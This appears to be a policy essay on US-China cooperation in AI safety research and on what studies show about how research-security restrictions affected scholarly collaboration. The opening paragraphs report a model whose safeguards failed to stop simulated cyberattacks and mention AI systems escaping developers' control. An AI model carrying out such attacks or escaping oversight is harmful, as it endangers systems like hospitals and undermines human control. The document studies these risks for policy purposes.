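Supporters of cooperation point out that an unsafe AI system can do damage far from where it was built. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack on a simulated network. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if told to and given initial access. Moonshot planned to release the weights within days, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. A criminal in any country could then use the model against a hospital in Ohio or Hunan. If Western researchers had helped Moonshot build better safeguards that users could not easily remove, their own countries would have benefited too.

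Scientists on both sides have made the same argument about more extreme dangers. Wasil and Durgin quote a paper from Peking University's computer science department warning that an "intelligence explosion" would by default end in catastrophe. They also quote Yoshua Bengio's testimony to the US Senate that humans could lose control of AI within a few years. A Western lead of three months would be little protection if a system escaped its developers' control in Shanghai.

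The other main reason to cooperate is verification, since neither side could rely on an AI treaty unless both trusted the methods for checking compliance.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes five conditions that make competitors more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, both gain a lot if both cooperate, both lose a lot if neither does, a competitor who cooperates alone loses little, and one who cheats gains little. The paper is about companies, but the conditions fit governments fairly well. China and the United States have much to lose together and little trust in each other, so the choice of project matters. With open research on open-weight models, a country loses little if the other side gives nothing in return, and since everyone can see the results, there is also little to gain from cheating.

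Shared research can still help a rival develop AI faster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a jointly developed monitor halved the yearly chance of a serious international accident with a Chinese system, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but saved Chinese developers two weeks on their next model. Western governments would have to decide whether two weeks of their lead mattered more than a one-percentage-point reduction in accident risk. Nobody has reliable estimates of either effect, and much of the disagreement about cooperation comes from different guesses. People who expect AI accidents to be rare and military competition to be fierce will prefer to keep the two-week lead.

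Past cooperation between rivals offers some guidance. The United States could share its early locks for nuclear weapons because they were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Similarly, researchers can share an interpretability method without revealing sensitive details of a closed model if they can demonstrate it on an open-weight one. The Open Skies Treaty allowed countries to fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory, using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the plane first or provide its own. AI testers could work under similar limits, for example by running an agreed set of tests on the developer's own computers. But as relations worsened, the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

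Rivals have also shared the costs of very large projects. The United States and Russia built the International Space Station with other countries, and several rival powers are paying for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that is nine years behind schedule. Bucknall and colleagues consider an AI equivalent, a shared computing centre for safety research, but they rate shared infrastructure as riskier than verification. They chose these historical cases to show why rivals cooperate, so the cases are no guide to how often such attempts fail.

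### What sceptics reply

Sceptics expect the benefits to be one-sided, and some history supports them too. American companies once set up joint ventures in China to reach its customers and hire its engineers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, these ventures significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry, with semiconductors a prime example. Kai-Fu Lee, the first head of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. But Western developers also benefited from the laboratory, because they used the residual networks it produced.

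Protecting the American lead could also benefit safety. Askell and colleagues argue that the front-runner in a long technology race has less reason to trade safety for speed when its nearest competitor is far behind. If leaks from safety research helped Chinese companies catch up, American companies might respond by testing their models less. This is a good reason to be careful with research on private models, but a weaker objection to open interpretability work, which probably affects the lead much less than chips and distillation do. The leading American companies are also racing each other, so they would still face pressure to trade safety for speed if China fell further behind.

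Another objection is that if governments exempted AI safety research from their restrictions, professors and applicants would have a reason to describe ordinary machine learning as safety research to gain access. They could often do so honestly, since the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad definition of safety research includes robustness and explainability. An exemption based on verifiable conditions would be harder to abuse. A university could require the project to use only public models and data, release its code, and keep its members away from other groups' unpublished work. A visitor seeking secrets would gain little from joining such a project, provided the university's network blocked access to that unpublished work.

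Pressure on scholars after they return is harder to deal with. A CSC scholar may do nothing wrong during four years in Delft, then go home to a job at a state university. Relatives may have guaranteed the scholarship contract, and Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services. Universities screening applicants cannot predict what officials will ask for later, and they can do little to protect a former scholar who wants to refuse. Chinese researchers who paid for their own studies can face the same pressure, as can those who live abroad and visit their parents.

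The host can only limit what a returned scholar can hand over. It can close accounts on the last day, restrict unpublished attacks to people who need them, and change shared passwords, but it can't take back what the scholar remembers or stop former colleagues from writing to each other. If a returned scholar asks for an unfinished dataset two years later, the request may be part of an ordinary joint paper or may come from an official, and the host often can't tell which. Sending only publishable material would make that uncertainty less dangerous, but it would slow honest joint work.

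## What restrictions have done to collaboration, as measured

Several research groups have tried to measure how much the restrictions have already reduced joint work. Some count co-publications, papers whose authors work in at least two countries. Others track the funding, output and careers of scientists with ties to China. Nearly all of these studies cover science in general, and none measures the effect of refusing China Scholarship Council (CSC) scholars.

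### Which fields lost foreign co-authors

If research security rules deter dangerous collaborations, China's foreign ties should have weakened most in fields with military uses. Caroline Wagner, a science policy researcher at Ohio State University, tested this prediction in *The Securitization of Science* (2026) and found the opposite. She used Scopus, a large database of publications, to find what share of China's papers in each field had a foreign co-author after 2018. She also graded each field's dual-use potential as high, medium or low, partly by whether it appears in American export rules and lists of critical technologies.

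The share fell in every field. It fell by 8 to 24 percentage points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and other health professions, but by only 3 to 6 points in computer science, engineering, materials science, chemical engineering and physics, all of which Wagner graded high.

Wagner's explanation is that scientists choose partners mainly for what they can contribute. Disclosure forms, funding rules and the risk of suspicion make it more trouble to work with any Chinese partner, so scientists drop partners they can easily replace and keep those they need. On this view, restrictions end the less important collaborations and leave the valuable ones, which worry governments most. Foreign partners still seem to be worth the trouble. From 2018 to 2022, China's internationally coauthored papers received 1.72 to 1.86 times the world average of citations for their field, while its purely domestic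 papers reached that average only around 2024 or 2025.

Wagner also compared the wording of about 9,000 computer science papers by authors in China with that of 14,400 worldwide, before and after 2018. The word "jamming" became half as common in the Chinese papers but almost five times as common worldwide. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese papers, and words like "agriculture" and "education" spread quickly. Wagner thinks researchers may have kept their foreign partners and described their work in safer terms.

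This is the weakest part of the study. Dual-use words as a group became more common in the Chinese papers than worldwide, and "drone" appeared about seven times as often as before. People trying to hide the military uses of their work would be unlikely to use such words more often. Some of the words that declined may also have been so rare in the sample that a few papers accounted for the decline. Wagner calls these results preliminary.

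### How a share can fall while the number rises

Researchers in China published about 604,000 papers in 2018, of which 464,000 had no foreign co-author. The other 140,000 were international, or 23 per cent. In 2025 they published 1.31 million papers, of which 1.08 million were domestic and 230,000 international, or 18 per cent. The international share fell by more than five points, but the number of international papers rose by 64 per cent. Domestic papers rose by 133 per cent, which pulled the share down. (The paper gives the growth in total output as 54 per cent, but its own figures work out at 117 per cent.)

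Wagner warns against reading the falling share as a decline in collaboration. The same warning applies to her comparison between fields, as two invented examples show.

| Field | International papers | Domestic papers | International share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 400, then 480 | 600, then 1,600 | 40%, then 23% |
| Engineering | 2,000, then 1,660 | 8,000 both times | 20%, then 17% |

In psychology and engineering, changes in the international share of papers are a misleading measure of how much collaboration changed. Psychology's share falls by 17 points even though its researchers write a fifth more papers with foreigners, while engineering loses a sixth of its international papers and its share falls by only three points.

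Wagner attributes the decline in the health fields mainly to the growth of domestic research in China. If she is right, the supposedly peripheral ties in those fields may not have dissolved. Showing that they did would require the number of international papers in each field and, preferably, a record of which pairs of researchers stopped working together.

The study has other limits, most of which Wagner lists. Scopus doesn't include classified work or collaborations that scientists were too nervous to start. The study cannot separate the effect of any policy from the effects of the pandemic or China's own growth. Its fields are very broad, so computer science includes work as different as radar jamming and film recommendation.

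### Why the headlines disagree

In July 2026, Chuang (2026) reported in *China's research ties weaken*, for the technology news site DIGITIMES, that Chinese academics seemed to be drifting away from international collaboration while Britain, Germany and the United States expanded theirs. The same month, Peng (2026) wrote in *Science in the crosshairs*, for the South China Morning Post, about a scientific "decoupling" between the United States and China. The two reports could easily be about different things. If the "drift" is a fall in the share of Chinese papers with international co-authors, the number of such papers could still be at a record high.

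The number of papers co-authored by researchers in China and the United States, however, has fallen. *Changes in co-publication patterns*, a 2022 study of China, the EU and the United States, found that the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was steeper than the decline between China and the EU. The timing suggests politics played a part. Simon and Wagner (2025), in the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, put the drop in co-authorship at about 20 per cent in recent years, with the sharpest falls in the most sensitive areas of engineering.

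That seems to contradict Wagner's finding six months later, but the later paper covers China's partners in all countries. A Chinese engineer who lost an American co-author may have found one in Singapore or Italy, which would keep the worldwide total up. In that case, researchers replaced some high-value ties instead of preserving them. This matters for work on verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China, because an Italian partner can't make the US government trust the result.

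European countries also differ, and Swedish papers with Chinese co-authors were still increasing in 2024. Funding can change well before the number of publications does. Bloomberg (2025) reported that Australian funding for projects with partners in China fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. Some papers from the better-funded years will have appeared only recently, so Australia's count of joint papers may overstate current collaboration.

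### American scientists with Chinese partners

Several studies follow American scientists through the China Initiative, because counts of papers cannot show what happened to the people who wrote them. The initiative was a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to early 2022. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, also began asking universities to investigate undisclosed foreign support.

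*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied the NIH investigations by comparing 35,140 life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Both groups had international careers, so a change that affected only the scientists with Chinese partners was probably related to China. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese partners published 2.1 per cent fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison group, and their papers received 10.1 per cent fewer citations.

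China's strict pandemic rules could explain some of this, since the data run to 2021. But the decline began in 2019 and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese partners, which fits the investigations better than the pandemic. The loss of citations is harder to interpret, because the papers may have been less useful or may have had fewer readers in China. Some of the 12 scientists the researchers interviewed said they were less willing to start new projects with people in China. Projects that never started would reduce publications only later, so the figures may understate the damage.

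The losses were larger in a study of all science and engineering. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were all from other countries. From 2019, the scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the comparison group.

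Many also changed their research topics. Those who did lost less funding on average, but switching did not protect early-career scientists, scientists of Asian descent, or people in fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware. Scientists who left research were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences.

Li and colleagues found the greatest harm in sensitive fields, where Wagner found the most resilience. Both could be right, because a field can keep producing international papers while the scientists who write them lose grants. But part of Li and colleagues' result comes from how they defined high-risk fields. They classed a field as high-risk if an above-average share of its scientists had stopped publishing, and people who stop publishing seldom win grants. They also can't tell how much of the lost funding came from rejected applications and how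 much from scientists who no longer applied.

### Fear and departures

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Most of this group feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Among all respondents, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States.

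Xie and colleagues could not draw a random sample because no list of such scientists exists. They warn that people with strong feelings were more likely to respond, and that respondents may have given the answers they thought were expected, both of which would exaggerate the harm. Thinking about leaving is also far short of actually leaving, and 89 per cent still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. But two similar surveys had similar results, and even half the reported level of fear would be high for people whose work is mostly legal, publishable research.

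Xie and colleagues counted actual departures by using the addresses on more than 2.3 million papers to find scientists of Chinese origin who had moved from the United States to China. The number was rising long before the China Initiative. In 2018, four to five times as many junior scientists returned as in a typical year between 2005 and 2010, and by 2021 the multiple was five to six outside the life sciences. The Initiative can therefore explain at most the recent acceleration. Those who returned were a very small part of the Chinese-American scientific workforce.

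A few departures can still matter a great deal in AI. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced his return to China in 2019 and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article widely shared on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending scientists like Zhu home. The article doesn't prove that Zhu left because of the Initiative, since Chinese universities were also offering returning scientists money, prestige and capable assistants.

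### Where the students went

The most detailed evidence on students comes from Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*. They collected CVs that researchers posted on ORCID, an online register of academics, and inferred from names which researchers were ethnically Chinese. Their enrolment data cover 129,223 people who began a doctorate in science, engineering or medicine anywhere in the world between 2008 and 2019.

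From 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American university, relative to other students. Flynn and colleagues describe this as a fall of 15 per cent, because 24 per cent of all the students in the data went to the United States. Among students from the best universities, the fall was 5.7 points. They estimate that, by 2019, about 5,760 fewer Chinese students had started American doctorates than would have otherwise. Graduates of American universities also became slightly less likely to take their first job in the United States.

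Most of the students who turned away from the United States seem to have studied abroad anyway, as enrolment in other English-speaking countries rose. Stanford loses a student who chooses Toronto, but that student can still write papers with people at Stanford and may join a Canadian AI safety group. The harm to international research is therefore smaller than one would estimate from the American figures, provided other countries keep admitting such students.

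Flynn and colleagues conclude that students were responding to perceived hostility. They doubt that formal rules caused most of the change, because it began two years before the China Initiative and the first new visa limits. It also affected ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China, and it was concentrated in Republican-leaning states. At one university in such a state, applications from Chinese citizens fell sharply compared with those from other foreigners, before any visa officer could have refused the applicants. A university in a Democratic-leaning state had no such fall. Two universities are a tiny sample, but the result fits the wider pattern.

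If so, repealing a rule might not bring the students back, and a hostile speech could do damage even if no rule followed. The study can't show the effect of the 2020 visa proclamation because its data end in 2019. People who post a CV on ORCID tend to publish more, so the estimates may not apply to ordinary students.

Later reports suggest that the decline continued. In *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?*, Chen (2026) writes that the number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen steadily in recent years. A computer science professor at a leading public university told The Wire China that it was now very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Neither report separates the effect of visa rules from the effects of the pandemic, cost or better universities in China.

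Flynn and colleagues also compared researchers already working in the two countries. In the United States, ethnically Chinese scientists published about 8 per cent fewer papers than similar colleagues after 2016 and were 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing in any given year. In China, scientists who had relied heavily on American research did about as well as those who had relied on British research. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, Simon (2026) argues that restrictions risk weakening the American talent system more than the Chinese one, because the American system is based on openness. The productivity figures are consistent with this up to 2019 but don't cover the much stricter measures that followed.

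### What is known about AI

Restrictions did not start the separation between American and Chinese AI research. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) analysed almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to find which countries work together more than their size alone would predict. In 2021, for instance, researchers in France wrote 198 AI papers with colleagues in Italy and 52 with colleagues in Tunisia. But France accounted for 15 per cent of Tunisia's international papers and 5 per cent of Italy's, so it was a more important partner for Tunisia than for Italy.

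Gallo and colleagues compared the worldwide collaboration network with random versions in which each country kept roughly its real number of partners and joint papers. Joint American-Chinese papers increased between 2000 and 2021, but fell further and further short of the number in the random networks. This gap was growing well before the China Initiative began in 2018, so the initiative can't be its only cause. Most of the other large producers of AI research also drifted apart from one another by this measure, which suggests some of the gap has little to do with Chinese-American politics.

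By 2021 Britain and Germany had moved closer to the United States in AI research and away from China, while the Netherlands, France and Italy had moved closer to both. The Dutch universities that have since refused CSC scholars may therefore be weakening one of the remaining links between the American and Chinese research networks, though the data end too early to show whether they have.

The evidence for the years since then is thinner. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the international share of machine learning papers fell between 2020 and 2024, and links this to less collaboration between China and the United States. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the number of joint Chinese-American AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. Growth had slowed markedly by 2021, to only 2.1 per cent, but the number was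 not yet falling. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that the partnership in AI had peaked in 2019. Her finding and the AI Index's could differ because they use different databases, or because one is a count of papers and the other a share.

WIRED counted slightly more papers at the NeurIPS conference with authors in both the United States and China than the year before, although their share of the programme fell. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that there had been "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, which is too gloomy for the field as a whole. Ren also said that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university, and that fear may be widespread.

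### The missing study of AI safety

No study isolates the effect of CSC bans on AI safety research. The best chart of American safety researchers' foreign co-authors stops in 2022, before most of the European refusals and all of the American funding bans of 2026. Researchers have begun to examine sensitive subjects more closely than Wagner could. *Emerging and established topics in drone research* (2026), for example, follows topics within one dual-use field from 2020 to 2025. Similar work on robustness or interpretability would show whether joint papers had declined, but not whether scholarship bans caused the decline.

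Because universities acted at different times, researchers could estimate the effect of bans on China Scholarship Council (CSC) students by comparing AI groups before and after each decision. Aarhus stopped admitting CSC students in 2023, Eindhoven and KTH stopped in 2024, and Groningen still accepts them. Within each university, the comparison should separate groups that used to take CSC students from groups that never did, because a general tightening of security checks would affect both. The outcomes would include papers with Chinese institutions, the number of doctoral students, and the group's total output. If the bans matter, groups that used to take CSC students should start to fall behind the others only after their own university's decision.

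A ban's effect on publications would take years to measure, since a student who started just before it might still be publishing four years later. The small number of students working on safety is a worse problem. If one in ten of the roughly 2,200 CSC doctoral students in the Netherlands in 2023 worked on AI, and safety made up two per cent of their work, as it did of AI research generally, that would be four or five people in the whole country. No statistical method could distinguish the loss of some of them from chance.

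A study of all machine learning groups would have a better chance of finding an effect, but safety researchers would then have to judge how far it applied to them. For safety itself, following individuals would be more practical. A university could list the CSC applicants whom its safety-related groups wanted to admit in the two years before and after a ban, and record where each went, what they worked on, and whether they ever wrote a paper with the group. Even 20 histories would show whether refused applicants usually found another Western group, continued the same work in China, or left the field. The groups' recollections would be less reliable, because a supervisor who lost a good student has reason to remember that student as exceptional.

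### Have the restrictions prevented transfers?

Evidence of benefit is even scarcer. The China Initiative produced 77 cases, according to an MIT Technology Review count cited by Flynn and colleagues. Xie and colleagues report that the authorities openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and criminally charged two dozen. These figures are a poor measure of how much knowledge reached China. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that many cases concerned wire fraud, tax offences or failure to disclose Chinese funding, and that courts dismissed several of the best-known ones. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after the arrest, by which time Chen's research group had dispersed.

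By July 2021 the NIH investigations involved at least 214 scientists, and about 90 per cent of the disclosed cases concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs. The main offence was again failing to report foreign support. Funders have good reason to punish this, because they can't judge conflicts of interest they don't know about, but failing to report a grant is different from stealing secrets.

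Trade secret cases are closer to the danger that governments describe. The Justice Department has said that about 60 per cent of its trade secret theft cases have at least some connection to China. This supports protecting companies' unpublished technology, but it doesn't show that visiting students were responsible or that turning them away would have prevented the thefts.

Counts of refused visas and rejected applicants don't measure prevention either, because nobody knows what those people would have done. Prevented leaks leave no record, and neither do unwritten papers. Intelligence services may know of plots that restrictions stopped and have good reasons to keep them secret. The lack of public evidence is therefore weak evidence that the restrictions achieve nothing, but it leaves universities with little to weigh against the losses they can see.

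Studies of Chinese research may offer indirect evidence of a security benefit. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China cited American papers less after 2016, especially recent and highly cited ones, so some knowledge may no longer have reached them. Yet those who had depended most on American work were not significantly less productive. Jia and colleagues found that output grew more slowly in both China and the United States in the biomedical fields that the NIH investigations affected most. But slower medical research in China is hardly a security benefit, and neither study measured what the Chinese military learned.

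Universities could estimate the danger before imposing restrictions by tracing where their former CSC students now work. They know the students' names, and most who stayed in research have since published under a new employer's address. If a university found that 30 per cent of its CSC graduates in AI had gone to defence institutes or the Seven Sons of National Defence, the case for restrictions would be much stronger than if it found 2 per cent. This count would be better evidence than most universities had when they decided. However, it would miss people who stopped publishing, including some who went into secret work, and a job at Beihang doesn't prove that anyone passed on something sensitive.
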